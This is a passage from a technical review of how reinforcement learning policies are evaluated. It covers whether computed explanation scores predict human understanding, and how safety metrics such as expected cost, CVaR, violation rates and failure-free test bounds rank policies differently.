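Two arguments for computed scores, both raised in *XRL-Bench*, are that user studies are expensive and that they are biased towards persuasive explanations. Veronese and colleagues prefer scores that don't depend on a particular user. A result from engineers may not hold for nurses, for example. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, adds that developers cannot tune a method automatically if people must test every setting. Huber, Limmer and André tried 4,918 combinations of settings for their saliency maps. Testing each combination on a different 100 people would have taken nearly half a million participants.

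Gyevnar and Towers start from the premise that an explanation should help a person, and they criticise the field's strong preference for measuring fidelity and return. They do not discuss how to validate a computed score, but their view implies that a score meant to measure explainability lacks construct validity if it has no relation to what people can do with the explanation.

Much of this dispute depends on what a researcher claims after computing the score. Mills and colleagues mention a trivial "explanation" that copies a network's weights. A computer could use it to predict the network perfectly, but a person would learn almost nothing from it. It would deserve a perfect faithfulness score, but that score would not show that people can understand the network. A researcher who claims only that a saliency map marks influential inputs can test this by changing those inputs, without recruiting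 anyone. If the researcher also claims that the map makes the policy easier to understand, that claim needs evidence from people, or from a score already checked against people.

The objection that a user study applies to only one audience is correct, but it also applies to computed scores. Gyevnar and Towers accept that an explanation designed for debugging may not help end users decide when to trust an agent. The explanation's computed score is the same for both groups, so if it helps developers but not end users, the score cannot predict its usefulness well for both.

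### Two studies with one decision tree each

The SILVER paper (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues) and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao) measured the fidelity of their surrogates and also ran user studies. Both used a task proposed by Kohler and colleagues, who had validated their own proxies only indirectly. Participants worked out by hand which action a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man would choose. They answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree once.

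Qian, Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 answers from 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. They describe their measures in the main text but report no accuracy, average response time or trust rating there. Qian, Guo and Zhao collected 200 answers from their 50 participants and present the results in charts, without giving the figures in the text. Both teams conclude that their methods preserve people's comprehension and trust, and Qian, Nguyen and colleagues also say that their method substantially improves understanding. Neither study had a comparison group that saw no tree or a different explanation, so neither can show an improvement.

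High accuracy would show that people with this background can follow this tree. If 90% of the answers were correct and independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points with 120 answers and 4 with 200. These margins only account for uncertainty from which people took part. There were four questions, so a single confusing one could lower the average by up to 25 points, however many people answered. The researchers would have needed more states to find out how well people can follow the tree in general.

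The studies also cannot show whether fidelity predicts human performance, because each tested a single tree, which gives only one fidelity score and one average accuracy. Calculating a correlation requires several of each. In the later paper, the two measures would also describe different trees, because Qian, Guo and Zhao calculate fidelity and return from the full trees but print them cut to three levels so that they are legible.

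There is a simple reason to expect fidelity alone to be a poor predictor. Someone who follows a surrogate without error will predict the original policy exactly as often as the surrogate agrees with it. Most people make mistakes, and if these are unrelated to the surrogate's own errors,

share of the original's actions predicted ≈ fidelity × share of states in which the person follows the surrogate correctly

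Suppose a small tree for the hospital robot has a fidelity of 80% and people follow it correctly 95% of the time, while a large tree has a fidelity of 95% but people follow it correctly only 70% of the time. Ignoring the occasional case where someone misreads the tree but still predicts the right action, people would predict about 76% of the robot's actions with the small tree and 67% with the large one. In a set of trees like these, higher fidelity would go with worse human performance.

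The computed scores within each paper also conflict. In the SILVER paper, one surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man matched the original on 82.9% of states but played poorly, while a tree for RoadRunner matched on only 54.7% and earned more than the original. Qian, Guo and Zhao found a similar reversal in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. For one agent, a decision tree had a fidelity of 78.0% and earned 45.6% of the original's return, while a logistic regression had a fidelity of 73.0% and earned 198.4%. They treat return as the main measure of success and fidelity as a secondary check, which suits a surrogate that will replace the original but not one meant to explain it. A researcher who used fidelity as a proxy for human understanding would expect people to find the decision tree more helpful, while one who used return would expect them to prefer the logistic regression.

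### Evidence from supervised learning

The closest tests of whether computed scores predict human performance come from supervised learning, mostly with image classifiers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested saliency maps on over 1,000 people. Participants studied images along with a classifier's answers and the maps, then predicted its answers for new images. The maps helped people discover that one classifier relied on a misleading cue, but did not help them understand another classifier's errors on everyday photographs. Faithfulness scores for the methods that produced the maps were poor predictors of how much the maps helped.

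In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a task closer to practical use. They asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a classifier's label for an image. Saliency maps were no more effective than showing similar images from the training set. In telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with the accuracy of the person and classifier together.

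These results cast serious doubt on the claim that a more faithful map is more useful. However, each study compared only a handful of methods. A score that cannot distinguish between several reasonable methods might still distinguish them from a useless one.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people used a model to estimate apartment prices. The models gave the same predictions but differed in whether they used two features or eight, and in whether people could see the formula. People who saw the formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict, which supports using size as a proxy for simulatability. But they did not follow the model's advice more closely when it was good. People who could see the formula were also worse at correcting the model's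 large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

These results may not apply to policies, because a robot's action changes what it will see next, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image. A person who mispredicts one turn may then imagine the robot in a different corridor and get every later step wrong. A score based on single decisions would not measure how these errors build up. People may also want to know the agent's goal, which no single decision reveals. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, explanations of the next action barely helped people identify that goal.

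Most people can also check an image classifier's answer themselves, for example by seeing that a photograph shows a dog. They often can't check an agent's move this way, because its benefit may only appear much later. But they can watch an agent act for a while, which may tell them more than any explanation of a single decision. The correlation between computed scores and human performance could therefore be weaker or stronger for policies than for image classifiers.

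### Machines in place of readers

Some researchers replace the human participant with a program that reads an explanation and tries to predict the policy. The program's success becomes the score. This computed score is a more direct proxy than node counts or deletion tests because the program has to use the explanation. Its weakness is that it assumes a person would use the explanation in the same way.

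#### Models of someone watching an agent

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied this assumption in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They simulated users who try to reconstruct the rest of an agent's policy from a summary of its actions. Some simulated users rely on imitation learning, which generalises directly from the actions in the summary. Others use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the actions and then predicts what an agent seeking that reward would do.

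A summary that helps one simulated user predict the robot's behaviour may mislead the other. Suppose a summary shows the hospital robot stopping for a doctor and for a visitor, and each must predict what it will do near an unattended bed. The imitator may predict that it will stop, because a bed also blocks the corridor. The other may infer that the robot loses reward for going near people and predict that it will drive round the bed.

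In simulations, Lage and colleagues found that reconstruction was worse when the method that chose the summary assumed a different type of user from the one who read it. When they then tested people, they found that people reasoned differently in different contexts, so no single simulated user is right everywhere. Matching the summary to the way people reasoned could improve their performance. Before using this kind of score in a new environment, a researcher would have to find out how people reason there.

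#### Language models as readers of programs

Bashir and colleagues give a program a high score if one language model can rebuild its behaviour from another model's explanation of the program. To check the method, they obfuscated some programs for a real-time strategy game, and the obfuscated versions scored lower than the originals.

This check is a sensible minimum requirement, because a score that rated scrambled code as highly as clear code would be useless. But normal programs differ much less from each other, and the check does not compare the scores with what human readers can do. Language models and people may find different things difficult. A model can keep track of 30 variables with meaningless names more easily than most people. It may also recognise a common strategy from a fragment of code and fill in the rest from memory, which would give a high score to a program that a newcomer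 finds baffling.

#### ALMANACS

ALMANACS uses GPT-4 as a machine reader to predict the behaviour of two smaller language models. It doesn't study reinforcement learning policies, but Mills and colleagues examined their machine reader more thoroughly than most researchers do. The smaller models answer yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. The questions come from templates with five blanks, and some of the phrases that fill the blanks appear only in the test questions. GPT-4 sees ten similar training questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation of it, and then estimates the probability that the model will answer yes to a new question. It doesn't see an explanation for the new question, because that might give away the answer.

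If the model answers yes with probability y and GPT-4's estimate is q, one of the benchmark's scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = y ln(y ÷ q) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y) ÷ (1 − q))

A perfect estimate has an error of 0. If y is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the error is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. The same formula would also apply to a robot that stops with probability 0.9 and a person who estimates it at 0.6.

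Mills and colleagues tested four types of explanation: counterfactual examples, the model's own written reasons, and two methods that mark influential words. Averaged over the topics, none did better than giving GPT-4 the same questions and answers without explanations. Explanations reduced the error on some topics and increased it on others. For one model, counterfactual examples reduced the error on harmful requests from 0.11 to 0.08, while the model's written reasons increased the error on moral dilemmas from 0.08 to 0.11. A simple statistical model with no explanations had an error of 0.06 on the moral dilemmas, lower than GPT-4's error with any type of explanation.

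This could mean that the explanations are uninformative or that GPT-4 cannot use them. To find out, Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true, and its predictions improved. Its results were also broadly consistent with those of people, with some disagreements. They therefore recommend the benchmark as a supplement to human studies.

The comparison with people covers only written explanations of yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would interpret a saliency map or a 1,000-leaf decision tree as a person would. The score also depends on which model reads the explanations. A newer, more capable model might predict the behaviour well from the examples alone, so the explanations could improve its predictions less. Researchers comparing results from different years would need to use the same model, and would have to repeat the comparison with people if they changed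 it.

### What a validation study would need

To find out whether a computed score predicts human understanding of policies, researchers would need many explanations of varying quality. They would compute the score for each explanation, give each explanation to a different group of people, measure how accurately each group predicts the agent's behavior, and then correlate the scores with the accuracies. The sample size is the number of explanations. With 4 explanations, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold falls to 0.63 with 10 explanations and about 0.36 with 30.

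The explanations should include several versions of the same type, such as trees of different sizes or saliency maps with increasing amounts of error. Otherwise a score could do well just by separating trees from saliency maps, even if it couldn't identify the better of two trees. Researchers should also choose the exact version of the score in advance. Huber and colleagues used four versions of the insertion test that ranked methods differently, and one of them could easily correlate with human performance by chance.

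Each explanation also needs enough answers, because random error in the measured accuracies tends to weaken their correlation with the score. Suppose the true accuracies that people reach with the different explanations have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.6 with the score. With accuracies of around 50%, the measured correlation would average about 0.57 with 200 answers per explanation and about 0.40 with 20.

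Such a study would be less expensive than one might expect from the debate about cost. Collecting 200 answers for each of 30 explanations means collecting 6,000 answers. Towers and colleagues paid people £5 to answer 16 questions, and at that rate the study would need 375 people and £1,875 to pay them. Preparing the explanations and recruiting participants would add to the cost, and experts would be much more expensive than people from a crowdsourcing site. But researchers would only have to do this once for each combination of score, environment, task and audience, and others could then use the score with some confidence.

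#### Choosing the agents and the questions

Participants should answer questions about held-out states, which did not appear in the explanations they studied, and should not receive explanations for those states. Otherwise they could read off the answer, as people could in studies where the explanation named the action. This design can't test explanations that people would normally consult when making a decision, so researchers who want to validate a score for those would need a different task, such as goal prediction.

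Mills and colleagues point out another way people can answer correctly without learning about the model. If a model is good at calculus, an explanation of calculus helps people predict its answers, even if the writer knew nothing about the model. Similarly, advice on playing Ms. Pac-Man well would help people predict a skilled agent. ALMANACS avoids this problem by using questions with no objectively right answer. For policies, researchers could include agents with unusual habits or planted flaws, which general knowledge of the game would not reveal.

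The no-explanation group that Gyevnar and Towers recommend would show how predictable each agent already is. The score should be correlated with the improvement over that group. A group that receives a description known to be correct would also be useful, as it was in ALMANACS. If even this group does no better than the no-explanation group, the task is too hard or the questions are unclear, and a low correlation would be weak evidence against the score.

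Researchers should also exclude policies that are trivial to predict. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* chose the same action on all 173,506 recorded steps. Its decision tree is a single leaf with perfect fidelity, and anyone who reads it will predict the agent perfectly. A few cases like this could create a strong correlation between the score and human understanding, even if the two were unrelated for the other agents.

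#### Reporting each environment separately

Combining environments can have a similar effect. Suppose researchers test 15 trees in CartPole and 15 in Ms. Pac-Man. In CartPole, fidelity ranges from 95% to 99%, and people predict the agent correctly about 80% of the time whichever tree they see. In Ms. Pac-Man, fidelity ranges from 70% to 75%, and they do so about 40% of the time with every tree. Across all 30 trees, the correlation between fidelity and people's accuracy would be close to 1, because the CartPole agent is easier for both trees and people to predict. Within each game, fidelity would not show which tree is more helpful. Researchers usually compute the score to choose between explanations of the same agent, so they need the correlation for each environment.

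None of the user studies of reinforcement learning policies by Towers, Septon, Huber, Zhang, Qian and their colleagues has this design. Saulières counted 55 user studies in the field, so another study may have it. The chess study by Puri and colleagues comes closest in one respect. SARFA ranked first of three methods both in agreement with expert players and in the number of puzzles people solved. But with only three methods, the same one would rank first on two unrelated measures a third of the time by chance, and the agreement score itself depended on experts' judgments.

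## Quantities used to score safety and how they rank policies differently

A simulator can record every cost a policy incurs, so researchers can score safety without a proxy for human understanding. But they still have to summarise thousands of recorded costs in a few numbers, and a policy that looks better on one number can look much worse on another.

Suppose a simulated robot runs in episodes of 1,000 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a marked danger zone. Policy A enters the danger zone on 20 separate steps in every episode, for a cost of 20. Policy B stays out of the zone in 98% of episodes, but in the other 2% it is stuck inside for all 1,000 steps, for a cost of 1,000. The cost budget is 25 per episode.

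In the formulas below, T is the number of steps in an episode, c_t is the cost at step t, C is the total cost of the episode, and d is the budget. E[ ] is the average over episodes, and P( ) is the share of episodes in which a given event happens.

### Expected cost against a budget

The usual score is the expected cumulative cost, measured in units of cost per episode:

expected cost = E[C], which must not exceed d

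Policy A has an expected cost of 20. Policy B has an expected cost of 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1,000, which is also 20, so both meet the budget. Expected cost indicates how much cost will build up over many episodes. After 10,000 episodes, either policy would have accumulated about 200,000. This is the right score for damage that adds up, such as scuffed paint on doors.

The score became standard through OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks with a separate reward and cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) recommended reporting the final policy's return, whether it meets its cost constraint, and the average cost over all of training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite and compared 16 algorithms on 54 environments. Its robots incur costs for events such as entering a hazardous area,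 touching a pillar or knocking a fragile vase.

The meaning of a policy's total cost depends on the cost signal. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes test environments that add a cost of 1 whenever the agent breaks a rule. In its driving task, a car incurs the same cost for hitting an obstacle as for leaving the road, so the total measures how many violations occurred, not how much harm they caused. Some tasks in *Saute RL* (2022) instead use a cost that varies with how close a pendulum is to an unsafe angle.

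A cost budget also means little without the episode length. *SCPO* (2023) allows a cost of 25 in 250 steps on two of its tasks and 0.2 in 250 steps on another. *Safe CoR* (2024) sets a threshold of 0.025 on a Safety Gym task. If that is an average per step, it equals a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps.

Discounting can change the score even more. Ji and colleagues define the constraint with a discounted cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, policy B's expected cost falls from 20 to about 2. Policy A's falls to about 18 if its 20 violations come at the start of the episode, but to about 0.001 if they come at the end. A discounted budget could therefore permit almost any amount of harm late in a long episode. Undiscounted totals are better for scoring a finished policy, because a person hit at step 980 is hurt as badly as one hit at step 1, though discounting may help an algorithm learn.

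### How often a policy violates a rule

A violation rate can refer to steps or episodes. If v_t is 1 when step t has a cost and 0 otherwise,

violation rate per step = E[v_1 + … + v_T] ÷ T

violation rate per episode = P(C > 0)

The rate per step is the share of its time the robot spends in the danger zone, which is 2% for both policies. When every violation has a cost of 1, this rate is the expected cost divided by the length of the episode, so it adds no information beyond the expected cost. The rate per episode is the share of runs with any violation, which is 100% for A and 2% for B. It suits cases where a single violation ruins the run, for example if the robot contaminates a sterile area by touching it.

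The probability of exceeding the budget is also a percentage of episodes:

probability of exceeding the budget = P(C > d)

The share of episodes with a cost above 25 is 0% for A and 2% for B, so the ranking reverses. This is the relevant score if the hospital can absorb a cost of 25 in one episode but no more. However, it depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 19, A would exceed it in every episode and B still in only 2%. The score also ignores the size of the excess, so B would get the same score if its bad episodes cost 26 instead of 1,000.

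Expected costs and violation rates also disagree for trained policies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trained a simulated swimming robot to stay within a speed limit. They combined two learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with two ways of adjusting the penalty for cost during training, called PID and ADRC. The finished policies had the following scores:

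| Training method | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 22.44 | 28.02% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.34 | 37.85% |
| PPO with ADRC | 16.77 | 14.16% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 19.03 | 12.16% |

With either penalty method, the algorithm with the lower average cost had the higher violation rate. The differences in cost are small and the table gives no margins of error, so the order could change with more tests. Still, a researcher who compared the two algorithms under PID by average cost alone would choose TRPO over PPO, although TRPO had about a third more violations.

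### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of episodes, in units of cost per episode. For the worst fraction α, it can be written as

CVaR = the smallest value, over all numbers η, of η + E[max(0, C − η)] ÷ α

To estimate CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes, an engineer can run 1,000 episodes, sort their costs and average the highest 50. For policy A, each of those 50 costs is 20, so the CVaR is 20. For policy B, about 20 of them are 1,000 and the rest are 0, so the CVaR is about 400.

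CVaR is the average cost of the worst episodes, so it depends on what fraction of episodes is included. Policy B's CVaR is 1,000 for the worst 1% of episodes, 40 for the worst half, and 20 for all episodes, which is the ordinary average. Researchers therefore have to report the fraction along with the score. Some papers call the average of the worst 5% "CVaR at 95%", which a reader could mistake for the average of the worst 95%.

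The 95th percentile of cost sounds similar to CVaR but ranks the policies in the opposite order. It is 20 for A and 0 for B, because B's bad episodes make up only 2% of the total and all fall above the cut-off. CVaR includes those episodes because it averages everything beyond the cut-off.

### The size and length of a violation

The scores based on total cost do not show whether the cost came from one terrible moment or many minor ones. Researchers can separate these cases with

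largest single violation = the highest c_t in the tested episodes

duration = the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost

The largest violation is measured in the units of the cost signal, and duration is measured in steps or seconds. The danger zone's cost is either 0 or 1, so the largest violation is 1 for both policies, but the longest violation lasts 1 step for policy A and 1,000 steps for policy B.

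Suppose instead that B's bad episodes each contained a single crash with a cost of 1,000. Its expected cost and CVaR would not change, but its largest violation would rise to 1,000, its longest violation would shrink to one step, and its violation rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.002%.

Severity is how far a violation goes beyond a limit. For a physical limit it may be in newtons or millimetres, and for a cost budget it can be written as

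average excess = E[C − d], counting only episodes that exceed the budget

Policy B exceeds the budget by 975 in each bad episode, while A never exceeds it. The following table uses the original version of B, which gets stuck in the danger zone.

| Score | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | 20 | How much cost builds up over many episodes? |
| Violation rate per step | 2% | 2% | How much of the time is the robot breaking the rule? |
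| Violation rate per episode | 100% | 2% | How many episodes include any violation? |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0% | 2% | How many episodes cost more than the limit? |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 400 | How costly are the worst episodes on average? |
| Largest single violation | 1 | 1 | How bad does one step get? |
| Longest violation | 1 step | 1,000 steps | How long does one violation last? |
| Average excess | None | 975 | How far over the limit are the episodes that exceed it? |

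Which policy is safer depends on what the danger zone represents. If it is a wet floor where each step leaves a mark, B is safer, because it leaves no marks in 98% of runs and no more than A overall. If it is the space in front of a fire exit, A is probably safer, because brief crossings are probably harmless, whereas a robot that blocks the exit for a whole episode could cause deaths.

### Limits on a single episode

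A constraint on expected cost does not limit the cost of any particular episode, because cheap episodes can offset expensive ones. It only limits how common expensive episodes can be. If costs are never negative, then for any amount k,

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] ÷ k

With a budget of 25, at most 2.5% of episodes can have a cost of 1,000 or more, and at most 0.1% can have a cost of 25,000 or more. In the danger zone example, no episode can have a cost above 1,000, whatever the budget, because an episode has 1,000 steps with a maximum cost of 1 each.

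The same is true of some stronger guarantees. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove under certain assumptions that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm uses during learning meets the cost budget. This is a substantial improvement on algorithms that may exceed the budget until they finish learning. But the guarantee covers only each policy's expected cost, so it would still hold if the algorithm used policy B for an episode in which the robot got stuck, at a cost of 1,000.

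*Saute RL* aims for a stricter condition, "almost sure" safety:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

Policy A meets this condition with a budget of 25 and B does not. The two types of constraint are equivalent when the budget is zero, because nonnegative costs average zero only if practically every episode has no cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this equivalence on Safety-Gymnasium tasks by setting the cost tolerance to zero for every method it compares. It also reports a safety probability. If this is the share of episodes without cost, policy A would score 0% and B 98%.

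A zero budget gives a robot an incentive to do nothing. If it were scored on safety alone, a robot that never leaves its charging station would get full marks. *SB-TRPO* partly accounts for this in its comparison by considering a method for the best safety score only if its reward is positive. A policy may also show no cost only because the test was too short, so a zero needs a confidence bound.

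### Consecutive violations

The expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, is a measure of duration designed for exploration during training. If L is the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in an episode,

EMCC = E[L]

It is measured in steps. It can distinguish between two training runs with the same average cost when the robot briefly touches the danger zone many times in one and repeatedly stays inside it in the other. For the finished policies, it is 1 for A and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for B, a difference that expected cost does not show.

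But EMCC also averages over episodes, so a policy with frequent short violations can score the same as one with rare long violations. If A's 20 violations were consecutive, both policies would have an EMCC of 20, although B can stay in danger fifty times longer. An engineer who wants to know the longest time the robot stays in danger would need the maximum over all episodes, or the CVaR of L.

Duration is also a poor guide to harm from impacts. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long violations lasted when simulated robots handled objects. On one set of tasks, the median longest period above a force limit was a single control step. Violations in which the robot tilted an object too far or pushed another out of place typically lasted dozens of steps. Scoring by duration would therefore rank tilting a cup slightly too far as much worse than a hard blow.

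### The Violation Severity Index

*SafeVLA-Bench* scores vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the 18 policies in its tabletop tests learned from demonstrations, and only two used reinforcement learning. The training method doesn't affect how the scores are calculated, because the calculation uses only recordings of what the robot did.

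The benchmark checks eight types of limit, such as the force of a contact or the angle of a held object. A simple count of violations treats a contact of 201 newtons (N) the same as one of 500 N if the limit is 200 N. Fan and colleagues therefore set a second, severe level for each limit and calculate

severity = min(1, amount beyond the limit ÷ (severe level − limit))

For contact force, the severe level is 400 N. A contact of 201 N has a severity of 1 ÷ 200 = 0.005, a contact of 300 N has 0.5, and a contact of 500 N has the maximum of 1. A collision between parts of the robot itself always has a severity of 1 because it has no meaningful scale. An episode's severity is that of its worst violation, or zero if it has none. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) averages episode severity over all episodes, so it has no unit and ranges from 0 to 1.

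This allows one score to combine newtons, millimetres and degrees, but equal severities do not mean equal harm. Tilting a cup by 30 degrees and pressing on a cupboard with 400 N both have a severity of 1, because each is twice its limit. A force of 4,000 N also gets the same score as 400 N, and a hundred severe blows in an episode get the same score as one. Fan and colleagues state that VSI measures neither absolute risk nor accumulated harm.

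Averaging over episodes causes the same problem as with A and B. A robot that presses with 204 N in every episode has a VSI of 0.02. A robot that stays within all the limits in 98% of episodes and hits something with at least 400 N in the other 2% has the same VSI. Fan and colleagues also use the average severity of only the unsafe episodes, which would be 0.02 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

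The next table compares four of the policies they tested on simulated kitchen tasks, with 900 episodes for each. An unsafe success is an episode in which the robot completes the task but violates at least one limit. The last column is the VSI divided by the share of episodes with a violation.

| Policy | Successes | Episodes without a violation | Unsafe successes | VSI | Average severity when unsafe |
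|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 0.268 | 0.45 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 0.222 | 0.47 |

Depending on the measure, three policies could be considered the safest or nearly the safest. RLDX-1 has the most episodes without a violation, π0 has the fewest unsafe successes, and π0.5 has the lowest VSI. The case for π0 is the weakest, since it has few unsafe successes partly because it seldom succeeds at all. Over half of its episodes include a violation, and its violations are the most severe of the four policies.

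Fan and colleagues checked how much the rankings depended on their limits by recalculating the scores with six moderate changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.87 for VSI and 0.81 for the share of episodes without a violation. Halving the force limits reduced tau for the second measure to 0.55, so a claim that one policy breaks fewer rules than another can depend on what counts as too much force.

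The force measurements are uncertain because the simulator calculates contact once per step, which smooths out brief, hard impacts. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded peaks may be inaccurate. Most force violations last only a few steps, so any inaccuracy affects the violations for which severity matters most. In a small test on a real robot arm, video still showed that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

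### The peak rolling violation rate

An average over a long test can hide a short period with many violations. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, addresses this with a peak rolling violation rate. For a window of W steps,

peak rate = the highest value, over the whole run, of (violations in the last W steps) ÷ W

The peak rate is the percentage of steps with violations in the worst period of that length. With a window of 1,000 steps, it is about 2% for policy A, and 100% for policy B if the test includes an episode in which policy B gets stuck. A test of 10 episodes has an 18% chance of including such an episode, and a test of 200 has a 98% chance. Any score based on a maximum tends to grow as the test gets longer, so peak rates are comparable only between tests of equal length that use the same window.

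Tomashevskiy trained agents to merge into traffic while the density, speed and aggressiveness of the other cars kept changing. Some agents had a shield, some had an extra penalty for risky actions when the traffic was about to change, and some had both. He trained each version in 10 runs of 20,000 steps. He also measured the average violation rate in the 1,000 steps after each change in traffic. Both scores measure safety during training, not the safety of the finished policy.

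| Version | Peak rate | Rate after a change in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.40% | 6.90% |
| Penalty | 4.15% | 5.60% |
| Shield | 3.35% | 5.10% |
| Both | 5.35% | 4.40% |

The shield alone had the lowest peak violation rate, while the combination of shield and penalty had the lowest rate after changes in traffic. Tomashevskiy explains the results by interactions between the shield and the penalty, but two rows of the table are impossible under the paper's definitions. Each period after a change is a window of 1,000 steps, so the average violation rate over these periods cannot exceed the peak over all such windows, yet it does in the rows for the penalty and the shield. The cause is probably an error in the calculation or an unstated difference in the data. Until someone resolves it, the ranking is unreliable and doesn't show that the two scores measure different aspects of safety.

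The 1,000-step periods after a change also don't isolate the agent's reaction to that change, because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing again at every step. Each period therefore contained about 500 further changes. The peak rate is still a sensible measure for a policy that faces changing conditions, but this experiment provides little evidence about which safety mechanism reduces it.

### The case for expected cost

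Expected cost has remained the standard despite these weaknesses because it is easy to estimate and optimise. To estimate it, an engineer runs the policy for some episodes and averages their total costs. The average uses every episode, whereas the CVaR for the worst 5% uses only one in twenty. This advantage is smaller for policies with rare disasters. In a test of 100 episodes, policy A would average a cost of exactly 20, but policy B would have a 13% chance of incurring no cost.

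The main advantage for optimisation is that costs add up in the same way as rewards. The expected cost from now on is the cost of the current step plus the expected cost from the next state, so an agent can learn to predict it with the methods it already uses to predict return. Vignola and colleagues point out that many classical planning results therefore carry over to constrained Markov decision processes.

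Researchers can also turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent tries to maximise

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

and after each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier λ:

new λ = old λ + learning rate × (measured expected cost − d)

The method sets the penalty weight λ to zero if an update would make it negative. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a budget of 25, a measured cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this method. Ray and colleagues found that such methods worked better on Safety Gym than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate algorithm that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

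The multiplier reacts with a delay, so costs often swing above and below the budget during training. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) therefore measures how often an algorithm exceeds the budget during training and how quickly it gets back within it. A faster reaction would not help the algorithm choose between A and B, because both have an expected cost of 20 and so change λ by the same amount. If their returns are also equal, training does not favor either one.

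Other scores are harder to optimise because they depend on what has already happened in the episode. If an agent must keep its total cost below 25, it needs to act more carefully after a cost of 24 than after a cost of 0, even if it is in the same place. *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can take it into account.

Engineers can use the same idea to express some of the other scores as expected costs. Suppose they add the running total to the state and define a new cost that is 1 at the step where the total first passes the old budget of 25 and 0 at every other step. The expected new cost is the probability of exceeding the old budget, which is 0 for A and 0.02 for B. With a new budget of 0.01, A passes and B fails. Ray and colleagues similarly argue that suitable cost functions can express a very wide range of constraints, so engineers still have to decide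 which harm to limit before they define the cost.

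## Evidence behind a safety score

A policy can have a violation rate of 0% after ten episodes in an empty corridor or a million in a busy ward, but only the second test would reassure a hospital. Engineers can support a safety score with test runs, a deliberate search for failures or a mathematical proof. All three assume that the safety rule is right, so engineers also need evidence that it covers what people would call unsafe.

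### Test runs without a failure

Suppose the hospital robot completes n test episodes without a collision. If it has a probability p of colliding in each episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound |
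|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A robot that collides in more than 3% of episodes has less than a 5% chance of completing 100 without a collision. For large n, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate after n collision-free episodes is close to 3 ÷ n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many episodes. Even 30,000 collision-free episodes, which give a bound of about 1 in 10,000, may not be enough. If the hospital's robots make 100 deliveries a day, a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 means one collision every 100 days on average.

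*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that the car is worth releasing. By the formula above, a 95% bound would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

The formula assumes that the episodes are independent. If the simulator has ten corridor layouts and both it and the policy are deterministic, running each layout 100 times produces 1,000 episodes, but 990 of them are repeats. The bound is then 26% at best, not 0.3%.

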